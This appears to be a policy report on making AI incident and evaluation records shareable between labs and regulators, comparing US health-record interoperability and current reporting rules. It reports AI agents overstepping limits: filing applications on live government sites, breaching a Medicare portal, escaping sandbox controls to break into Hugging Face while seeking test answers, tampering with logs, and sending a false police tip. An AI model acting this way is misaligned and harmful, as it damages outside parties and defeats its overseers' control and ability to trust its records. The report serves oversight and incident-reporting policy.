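# Making AI incident and evaluation records shareable across labs and regulators

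## The records, their holders and the health record precedent

Organisations that build, test, use or oversee artificial intelligence (AI) systems keep two main kinds of record about what those systems do. An incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a limit set for it. An evaluation record gives a test result and the details needed to interpret it: the model, the settings, the metric and who ran the test. Companies, testers, governments and volunteers mostly write these records in their own formats, so a record that is clear to its author is often of little use to anyone else.

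Interoperability is the ability of separate organisations to exchange records and use them without reworking them by hand. AI has little of it so far. American health care has been working towards it for patients' records since the 1980s and is the most useful precedent, though an imperfect one.

### Two kinds of record

Suppose a developer is testing an agent, meaning an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task on its own. The agent's job is to fill in a practice copy of a city's building-permit form. The copy fails to load, so the agent finds the real form on the city's website and files three applications there. The developer's incident report, cut to the essentials, might look like this:

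| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Developer A |
| System | Test agent running on Model M, version of 3 July |
| Start date | 14 July |
| Date of detection | 30 July |
| End date | 2 August |
| What happened | Agent could not load the practice form, found the live one and filed three applications |
| Effect | Three false applications in the city's queue |

The case is invented but plausible. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts how the AI company Anthropic disclosed a similar real case in October. A model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. The department processed none of them. Nobody had hacked the model or told it to use the live site.

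US agencies now call such events control incidents. The term comes from voluntary guidance by NIST (the federal standards institute), the National Security Agency and CISA (the federal cybersecurity agency). *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not the event affects anyone outside. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.) A near miss is an event that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. If a network filter had stopped the permit agent before it reached the live site, the developer would probably have had a near miss to record.

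Now suppose that an outside laboratory tests the same model for abusive language. Its evaluation record might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator | Lab B, independent of the developer |
| Model | Model M, version of 3 July, through the developer's own service |
| Test | 200 prompts meant to provoke abusive replies |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7 (how much chance enters the choice of words); one reply per prompt |
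| Metric | Share of abusive replies; lower is better |
| Result | 0.31 |

Usually only the final score reaches a headline or a ranking, and on its own it can mislead. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, an older model with two published scores on the same test, MMLU: 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because they came from different evaluation harnesses, the software that runs tests on a model and logs the results. To find out why two scores differ, a reader will often need the instance-level data behind them, which in the 200-prompt example would be the prompts, the replies and a mark for each reply.

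An evaluation can also be an incident, and so produce both kinds of record. For example, Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that in the summer of 2026, security researchers at OpenAI ran an evaluation without enough safeguards to stop their models from compromising another AI company's systems.

### Who holds the records and who wants them

Developers hold the most records, including their agents' logs and internal test results, and they are often the only ones who know that something went wrong. Anthropic, for example, told the government about the visa applications. But developers tend not to share what they learn from others. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have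 the same weakness.

Deployers, the organisations that use a developer's model in a product or business, see things the developer may not, such as what the user was trying to do, which tools the agent could reach and who was harmed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that cloud providers and partner companies can also hold signs of an incident, and that no single party sees them all. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. It is not yet settled who should record what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to be clarified.

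Outside evaluators (universities, companies, non-profit groups) mainly hold evaluation records. They want access to models and to other people's results in a form they can compare with their own. National AI institutes are government bodies that test models and write guidance. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect AI, a test harness that many outside testers use. Its US counterpart is part of NIST and helped to write the October guidance. An institute has reason to want both incident and evaluation records, since an incident in use is evidence about whether the tests covered the right problems.

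Regulators mostly want incident reports. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. In California, developers of the most advanced models must notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, and New York has adopted California's definition of these incidents. The US federal arrangements are newer. According to Hoefer, a White House task force declared in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then assigned Emil Michael, a defence official, to design a process for it.

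Public incident databases draw chiefly on news stories and submissions. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares several of them. The AI Incident Database groups public reports into one record per incident. The AIAAIC Repository is a hand-curated collection that includes controversies as well as incidents. A tracker at MIT relabels the AI Incident Database's records by cause and subject. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that clusters news coverage. The registry itself also records the mechanism by which an agent failed. All of these depend on someone speaking publicly about an incident, so they would miss the permit case unless the developer or the city disclosed it.

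### Sharing, reporting and responding

These parties share records for different purposes, and a format that suits one purpose may suit another badly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one.

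| Activity | Timing | Direction of flow | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Ongoing, usually with no triggering event | Many-way, among companies, researchers and governments | Learning and prevention |
| Incident reporting | After an event, within a fixed window | One-way, typically from company to authority | Oversight |
| Incident response | In real time, once someone has identified an incident | Depends on the case | Containment and repair |

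On the last direction, the Frontier Model Forum's slides for the NIST workshop are more definite: response runs two ways or many.

In the permit case, the developer responds by cutting off the agent and phoning the city's web team. It reports by notifying any authority entitled to notice, if the event meets that authority's threshold. Sidhu and colleagues give the European reporting deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. Sharing might come weeks later, when the developer tells other laboratories that agents look for a live site when a practice one fails.

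The Forum worries that companies will tell competitors less about flaws if doing so also triggers a duty to tell a regulator. This is plausible, but also to be expected from a body whose members would carry the reporting duties, and the same paper favours narrow definitions of a reportable incident and voluntary channels for near misses. Whatever the merits of those preferences, the distinction between the three activities is useful because each needs different things from a record. For example, a record is of little use to other engineers without a finished analysis of causes, which a notice due in two days cannot contain.

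Some channels have features of both reporting and sharing. The October guidance sets up voluntary notice to the government of both control incidents and near misses. The information goes to the government, as it does in reporting, but nobody is required to send it, which is closer to sharing.

### Four levels of interoperability

Two organisations can succeed in exchanging a record and still fail to use it. Health care has a standard way of locating the failure. HIMSS's *Interoperability in Healthcare*, from the main professional society for health information systems, distinguishes four levels, which in plain words are transport, structure, meaning and organisation. (HIMSS calls them foundational, structural, semantic and organizational.)

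At the transport level, one system can securely send data that the other can receive. At the structure level, both sides agree on the format of every field. At the meaning level, they interpret each field's contents the same way, usually because they use the same published definitions and code lists. The organisation level covers the policies, law and trust that must be in place before anyone may send data.

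*Health Data Standards and Terminologies*, from the US National Library of Medicine, illustrates the levels with a hospital in Cincinnati and the welfare system that looks after some of its young patients. At the first level, the hospital can exchange data of any sort with the welfare system. At the second, it can use the types of file it receives. At the third, both sides define a given blood test in the same way. At the fourth, they agree on rules for sharing, consent and privacy.

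Developer A's incident report can pass the first two levels and fail the third. If the developer sends it to a regulator, the file may arrive intact, and the regulator's software may find every required field and a valid date wherever there should be one. But the European Commission's reporting template does not formally define its fields for start date, end date and date of detection. Sidhu and colleagues note that the end date could be the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Developer A entered 2 August because it cut the agent's internet access that day, but the city did not clear the last false application until 20 August. A regulator using the report to work out how long the harm lasted would get 19 days instead of 37.

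No software would flag the error, because the file is correctly formatted. Failures of transport are obvious, and failures of structure usually are too, but a failure of meaning produces wrong numbers in a table that looks normal.

Evaluation records can have the same problem. Without the metric line in Lab B's record, 0.31 could mean almost anything. Batzner and colleagues observe that it is a good score on a measure of toxicity, where lower is better, but a poor one on a coding test, where higher is better.

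The fourth level can block an exchange even when the other three work. In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share certain safety information. Much of the work went into its legal design, because the companies had to be able to talk candidly without giving up intellectual property or breaking competition law. The agreement also limits what a recipient may do with the information.

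### The arithmetic of a common format

Agreeing on structure and meaning takes effort, but one reason to do it is that a shared format reduces the number of converters needed when there are many formats. If organisations instead translate directly between *n* formats as the need arises, and everyone wants to read everyone else's records, they need *n*(*n* − 1) one-way converters. With a shared format, each existing format needs only one converter into it and one out of it, or 2*n* in all.

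Batzner and colleagues found 31 formats in a collection of results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Translating directly between every pair of formats would take 31 × 30 = 930 one-way converters, while translating through a shared format would take 31 × 2 = 62. Adding a 32nd format would require 62 more converters with pairwise translation, but only two more with a shared format. With three formats, both approaches need six converters, which may be why small groups seldom feel the need for a standard.

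The figure of 930 converters is an upper limit, since nobody needs to convert between every pair of formats. An archive that only collects records could manage with 31, each converting one format into the archive's own. Some of the 31 formats are also hard to convert by any method. Academic papers, for example, are a common source of results, and each lays out its tables in its own way. The Every Eval Ever schema, which defines in machine-readable form what fields a record has and what they may contain, is an attempt at a common intermediate format.

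A converter cannot add information that was missing from the original record. In the same collection, 98% of rows omit the service through which the tester reached the model or mark it as unknown. A common format makes such a gap visible, but only the person who ran the test could have recorded the missing information.

### Health records since 1987

Hospitals met the converter problem early. In the late 1970s and 1980s their billing and registration mainframes ran separately from the newer systems in individual departments, and connecting any two meant paying for a custom interface. Tiwari, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack*, repeat the period's phrase for the result, "islands of automation". There was a second kind of fragmentation too. Medical records usually stay where a clinic or hospital produced them, so a patient who moves between sites leaves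 pieces behind, as *The Patient Role in a Federal National-Scale Health Information Exchange* explains. The main American responses were these:

- 1987, HL7. Health Level Seven, a non-profit standards body, began work on common message formats so that hospital systems from different makers could exchange data directly. HL7's *The Global Authority on Healthcare Interoperability* describes the aim as "a universal common framework" for health data.
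- 2009, the HITECH Act. Its purpose was to get hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records and put them to meaningful use, which included exchanging information. Tiwari and colleagues put the spending at over 30 billion dollars.
- 2011 to 2014, FHIR. HL7 designed this newer standard for the web, so that software could request one small unit of a record at a time. *Musculoskeletal Disorder (MSD) Health Data Collection, Personalized Management and Exchange* dates the start of work to 2011 and the first publication to 2013, while *Designing Interoperable Health Care Services Based on Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources* places the formal introduction in 2014.
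- 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act. By then the records were electronic, and the act was meant to make them move. It set out measures against information blocking, the legal term for practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of records, and it called for a national exchange framework.
- 2022, TEFCA. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement is that framework: one set of governance, policy and technical rules under which separate networks can connect. According to Barker, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Health Information Technology for Enhanced Patient-Centric Care*, the government designated the first networks in late 2023. The veterans' and military health systems joined in November 2026, as Pennic (2026), in *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*, reported.

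The effort had measurable results, which is one reason to study it. Barker and colleagues, who work in the federal office responsible for health information technology, report that in 2014, 23% of hospitals could at least sometimes find, send, receive and integrate outside records. By 2023, 36 years after HL7 was founded, the figure was 70%.

### How AI records differ from patient records

Far fewer organisations hold the most important AI records than hold health records. The United States has roughly 400,000 office-based physicians, in addition to its hospitals. The Forum's sharing agreement began with six companies, and Batzner and colleagues found that five companies account for 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated AI systems. Six companies can agree on a format more easily than 400,000 physicians can. But if one of the six stays out, a large share of the evidence will be missing.

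Matias and Zhang argue that incident reporting must reach beyond the leading developers, because anyone can download and run an open model. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had also deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools. When one of these tools goes wrong, there may be no lab with a log of the event.

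AI records also describe something that changes much faster than a patient's identity. A patient remains the same person for decades, with a name and date of birth that rarely change, while a developer may replace a model within months. Even a model's name and version may not fully determine its behaviour, since the same model can give different results when different companies host it. FHIR took about three years from first work to formal introduction, and an AI standard that took as long would probably appear after many of the models it was designed for had gone out of use.

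Patients have a personal interest in their health records and a recognised claim to see them. By 2023, 97% of US hospitals offering inpatient care let patients view their records online, and TEFCA's designers expected patients to retrieve their own records through it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the person or organisation affected by an incident, who may not know that there is anything to ask for. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company detected it in late September and the department heard about it in early October, a delay that the police criticised. The police could not have requested a record of an event that the developer had not yet noticed. The pressure to release AI records therefore has to come largely from law, contracts or the holders' own interests.

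The last difference is the harm a leak can do. A stolen medical record mainly harms the person it describes, but an AI record may contain a method that any reader can reuse, such as the exact wording of a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement covers exploitable flaws of this kind, threats to the models themselves, and dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A health care exchange can often remove a patient's name and keep the medical information, whereas the dangerous part of a jailbreak may be exactly what another laboratory needs to test its own model. Candid incident reports also carry a legal risk because they can show what a company knew and when. Hoefer notes that this could be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident.

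## Deciding what the exchange is for and which events it covers

Before anyone designs fields, the members of an exchange have to agree on what they want the records for and which events should produce one. An AI incident record has no obvious first use, whereas most decisions about a hospital record's contents follow from its use in caring for the patient. A regulator considering a fine, an engineer at a rival laboratory and a city clerk with three false applications in the queue would each want a different document about the same event.

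### What the records are for

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when governments add reporting rules one at a time without first agreeing on what the reports are for. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a US government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents to federal bodies. Of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements, only three accept another agency's form. Healey argues that attempts to harmonise these rules will keep failing until governments know what information they need. He suggests asking what actions and decisions a report is supposed to drive, because the answer determines how fast the report must arrive and what fields it needs.

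The test carries over to AI easily. Applied to four purposes an exchange might serve, it gives roughly this:

| Purpose | Decision the record supports | Speed | Detail | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency response | Whom to warn and what to shut off | Hours | Little: the system, what it can reach, who is exposed, whom to phone | Only responders and those affected, until the danger is over |
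| Enforcement | Whether a company broke a rule | Days for the notice, months for the evidence | Names, dates, preserved logs, who knew what and when | Closed during the inquiry, but the company must be identifiable |
| Learning across the industry | What other developers should change | Weeks or months | Causes, conditions, which safeguards failed, what fixed them | Names can go, but the technical lesson has to reach competitors |
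| Statistics | Where to direct attention, and whether things are getting worse | Quarterly or yearly | A few coded fields, defined the same way every time | Totals only |

Mixing up these purposes has already caused trouble. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government, then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to complete its investigation. Other laboratories need the completed investigation, but the people running the portal needed to be called right away.

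Victims, as well as the authorities, may need a warning. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) explains that American states wrote their data breach laws so that consumers could protect themselves from identity theft, while most federal rules inform regulators who manage risk. In testimony to a House committee, Miller (2021) likewise separates notices about exposed personal data from reports of security incidents. A notice to the public has to include instructions on what to do, which a notice to a regulator can leave out.

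Organizations can learn from incidents under more than one level of secrecy. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, takes reports from its members, removes identifying details and sends the result to everyone. In WaterISAC's *Cyber Resilience*, a staff member calls this kind of reporting the reason such bodies exist. *Learning from Cyber Incidents*, which uses aviation as a model, recommends that a board of investigators publish its reports as far as practicable. Independent investigations are rare in cybersecurity, and reliable data often disappears when web links stop working. Anonymous digests probably bring in more reports, while published investigations leave a fuller account of each case.

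Statistics require the least detail, so they can be used to answer the fewest questions. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) collects reports of personal data breaches. *Record breach reports to the ICO* (Heaton, 2026) cites figures showing that reports from charities and voluntary organisations rose from 79 to 145 between the second and third quarters of 2026. The data does not show why. Attackers may have targeted charities more often, or charities may have become better at noticing and reporting attacks.

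Learning is the best candidate for the main purpose of an exchange that joins laboratories and regulators. An enforcement agency can usually demand its own documents, and in an emergency people need to phone each other before they use a database. Anyone can produce statistics by counting well-coded learning records, whereas yearly totals don't show what caused an incident. However, much of the benefit of learning goes to competitors, so an exchange built around it has to give companies a reason to take part.

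### Triggers and deadlines

No government has designed its rules around Healey's question, and the rules differ in which events they count. Sidhu and colleagues, whose paper the first section drew on, find two broad groups of definitions. Some require harm to have happened, while others also include events that could have caused it. The main definitions compare as follows.

| Instrument | What triggers it | Deadline | Near misses | Status, December 2026 |
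|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | A death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | No | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice, for the most powerful general-purpose models | The same "serious incidents"; non-binding Commission guidance adds cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay | Not in the act's definition | In force |
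| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; certain deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Only the deception clause | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | As in California | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| OECD definition | Harm to health, property, communities or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of rights | None | No | A definition, with no duty attached |
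| US control incident and near miss | An agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, with or without outside harm | Voluntary notice | Yes, under a definition of their own | Published October 2026 |

The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties for general-purpose models, but the duty to report comes from the act itself.

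California's threshold is higher than its wording may suggest. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Every trigger except the deception clause requires a death, an injury or harm on that scale. The deception clause covers a model that tricks its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in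 a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York adopted this definition after an earlier version of its act had tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. It also set a shorter deadline, which the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta add that, from the beginning of 2027, Illinois will also require reports within 72 hours, under essentially the same definition.

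The American definition of a control incident has a different basis. NIST, NSA and CISA note that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A control incident need not involve hacking, so an agent that makes an unauthorised payment could qualify. The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. They leave severity scores for future work, so for now each developer has to decide what counts as a "significant" action.

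The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The EU's AI Office, which supervises those models, was due to gain its full enforcement role a year later, and ComplexDiscovery reported that the amendments of summer 2026 did not change that date. The amendments delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, ComplexDiscovery gives 2 August 2028.

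The delay's effect on Article 73 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the Article 73 duty concerns high-risk systems, and the delayed sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. In practice, the duty probably applies to few systems before December 2027.

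### The Hugging Face case

The differences matter most when a real event falls between the definitions, as one did in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Looking for the answers to the test, they broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

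Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the incident to its own testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and that its investigators made the connection on 20 July. The next day, OpenAI (2026) published preliminary findings in which it called the incident unprecedented.

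| Instrument | What decides the case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 | The agents ran on models under internal test, not on a high-risk system in use | Outside its scope |
| EU Article 55 | Whether a break-in at another company is a "serious incident" | Disputed; OpenAI notified the AI Office |
| California SB 53 | No death, injury or catastrophic harm | Below the threshold, according to state officials |
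| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | Not yet in force; probably the same answer |
| OECD definition | Whether compromised servers and stolen credentials count as harm to property | Probably an incident |
| US control incident | Agents defeated their operator's controls without instruction | An incident, had the definition existed in July |

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the event "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This is plainly right for the clauses that require death, injury or catastrophe, but the deception clause is a closer call. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and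 Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the act excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. Yet the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deception in question, and OpenAI had designed this one to elicit hacking. Anyone arguing for a duty to report would still have had to show that the log tampering demonstrated a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is hard to do. Anyone who writes an exemption for tests should specify how far it applies to behavior that the tests were not designed to elicit.

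The European position is no more settled. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Cybersecurity breaches count under the Commission's guidance, but that guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway, and the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

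Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the failure with OpenAI's agreement. Greenblatt, of Redwood, says about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Mission Local gives a longer window, starting on 26 June. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. Their report is therefore useful to an engineer studying how agents behave together, but much less useful to an enforcement agency trying to establish what the company knew and when. California's attorney general has announced a separate investigation.

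A deadline also needs a starting point, and the choice can move the deadline by weeks. According to OpenAI's account, in late May an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. If discovery means the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, a 72-hour deadline would have ended on 23 July and a 15-day one on 4 August. If it means the late May observation, the 15 days would have ended around 10 June, a month before the break-in.

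### Whether to include near misses and internal use

Those observations in May are the best concrete argument for a wide scope. Exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission are not harms in themselves, so a rule based on harm would probably not have covered what the team saw. Under the October definition, it would probably have counted as a control incident. There may also have been harm outside the company, since Mission Local relays a Reuters report tying OpenAI to a separate incident that month in which agents hijacked a German website. A report in June might have led someone to ask, before the hacking tests resumed, whether the controls were adequate. This is hindsight, and a duty to tell a regulator does not by itself get information from one team to another inside a company, but it does force somebody to classify what the first team saw.

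*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, bases its case on the same event. It recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use, and that the more serious cases be investigated independently. The public learned of the recent incidents through independent research, breached companies, government evaluators and developers' own disclosures, which GovAI takes as a sign of important gaps in the existing requirements. OpenAI also asked for a stricter version of SB 53 after its own event fell outside the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

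Older industries offer some support for covering near misses. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) finds that American incident rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biology include near misses or early warning signs. Ortega proposes that before releasing an advanced system, a developer should write a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk of harms such as a large cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in that argument would be an incident, and the developer would have 24 hours to report it.

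This is an elegant way to avoid a fixed list of harms, but developers that make few claims would have little to report. The proposal also deals with systems already in public use, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face event unless developers wrote such cases for internal use as well, which Ortega mentions as a possibility in a footnote.

The first argument against a wide scope is the burden of reporting. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, published complaints about cybersecurity regulation from three critical infrastructure sectors. According to *GAO report spotlights industry's concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026), the sectors' representatives said conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder.

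Short deadlines also cause problems. Another Wiley article, *Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming*, argues that 24 hours is often too little time to establish reliable facts. Companies then send preliminary information to comply, the government may act on errors, and the people who should be containing the incident spend their time on updates. California's Office of Emergency Services defended its narrow scope on different grounds, telling Mission Local that the legislature had not meant SB 53 to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

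Another risk is that nobody reads the reports that arrive. Sidhu and colleagues note that companies' own monitoring already produces so many alerts that people have to sort them regularly, at considerable cost. A state office with a small staff would presumably struggle more. SB 53 makes some allowance for this by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but letting it choose whether to review those from the public.

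Most of these objections concern deadlines and duplicate forms, and they apply much less to near misses. A near miss usually leaves nothing to contain by the time someone writes it up, so the report can wait and go out in a batch. California has a roughly similar channel. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They could include a list of near misses with it.

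This approach fits METR's proposal that companies log all incidents in which agents clearly violate their developers' or users' intentions, and investigate only the most serious in depth (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

Over-notification is the harder objection to judge because it depends on numbers that nobody has yet. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies. A regulator could read dozens of reports, but the total could grow quickly as companies run more agents and watch them more closely. The total would also depend heavily on how companies count incidents. The Hugging Face event could be one incident or 1,200, one for each agent, and Sidhu and colleagues list the treatment of repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems. An exchange should therefore adopt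 a counting rule when it starts admitting near misses. Keeping one record per underlying cause, with the number of occurrences inside it, would remove most of the volume while preserving most of the information.

### One record for several thresholds

The definitions do not fit inside one another, so an exchange cannot simply adopt the widest and let each authority pick out the events that meet its own. The Hugging Face event was a control incident but fell below California's threshold. If a person asked a model for help in making a chemical weapon, got expert instructions and killed 60 people, that would be a critical safety incident in California but not a control incident, because the model did what the person told it to do. An exchange that used only the American definition would exclude the chemical weapon case, which is the worse of the two events.

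The solution is to record facts and leave the legal conclusions to each regime. A few facts decide most of the questions in the tables above: what harm occurred and how severe it was, whether anyone instructed the system to do what it did, what stage the model was at (training, testing, internal use or public release), whether it deceived its developer, and when someone first noticed the event. Each authority can then apply its own rule as a filter on the same record. In the invented example from the first section, a permit agent filed three false applications with a city. The record would show an uninstructed action during a test, no injury and a minor effect on a public office. The control incident filter would probably select it, but California's would not.

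Filters of this kind can flag a possible match, but a person has to decide, because words like "serious" and "materially increased" call for judgement. A shared term also cannot safely replace the facts. SB 53, for example, defines "critical safety incident" in two ways. Unauthorised access to model weights counts under its reporting rules if it leads to death or bodily injury, but its whistleblower protections also cover access that leads to property damage. A reader who saw only "critical safety incident: yes" in a record would not know which definition the incident met.

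One record can also meet several deadlines if it can be updated. The first version has to meet the shortest deadline that applies, so it should contain only what someone can know by then. Later versions add the evidence and the causes. California already permits amended reports. New York will ask for the same four items as California, which IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, lists as the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use. Only the reasons depend on a legal definition, and both states use the same one, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to both.

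The states have also left room for a common federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, and a developer may then follow that instead. The law firm Davis Polk notes that New York's new office will also be able to approve federal alternatives.

The October guidance is an obvious candidate, but its definition of a control incident leaves out harm that people direct, so on its own it might not qualify as equivalent. Before choosing this route, a developer should also consider that once it declares it will follow a designated document, failing to meet that document's standards violates the state law. Practices that are voluntary at the federal level would therefore become binding in California.

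### Signs of a wrong choice

If the threshold is too high, the register will be empty, and it will be hard to tell whether nothing serious happened, the definition excluded what did happen, or companies are not reporting. California is close to this position. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the state definitions. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with names removed, and the first may contain very little.

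Comparing the register with events that became public by other routes can distinguish between the explanations. In 2026 those events included the Hugging Face break-in, the Medicare breach and similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. If most of the events engineers are discussing are missing from the register, the threshold is too high for learning. The same threshold might still suit a state emergency office that only wants to hear about catastrophes, so the purpose has to be decided before the threshold.

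A reporting threshold that is too low brings in too many minor reports. British organisations reported 4,604 personal data breaches in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures Heaton relays, and attacks caused 1,371 of them. The other 3,233, or 70%, included everyday mistakes such as misdirected emails. A privacy regulator has good reason to count these, but the same mixture would be nearly useless to a team on call for dangerous AI behaviour. Signs that an AI exchange had set its threshold too low would be near-identical reports, a growing backlog and very few cases in which anyone asked a follow-up question or changed anything. The remedy is to raise the threshold for immediate notice and move the smaller events into periodic batches rather than discard them, since they include the near misses.

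Either mistake is easier to correct if the rules provide for a review of the definition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover "critical safety incident", the term whose definition kept the Hugging Face case out of the register.

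## Designing the incident record

An exchange that records facts and leaves legal conclusions to each authority still has to decide which facts to record. Several bodies have drafted similar forms for AI incidents, but a record loses meaning when it moves from one form to another, and none of the forms adequately covers failures involving AI agents.

### The existing templates

The OECD's form has the widest scope. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible fields from four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's own monitor. They kept the 10 that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 to fill gaps, for a total of 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, details of the submitter, the AI system's link to the event, the severity and the type of harm.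 The date, the name of the system and the name of its developer are optional, so a report can be complete without any of them.

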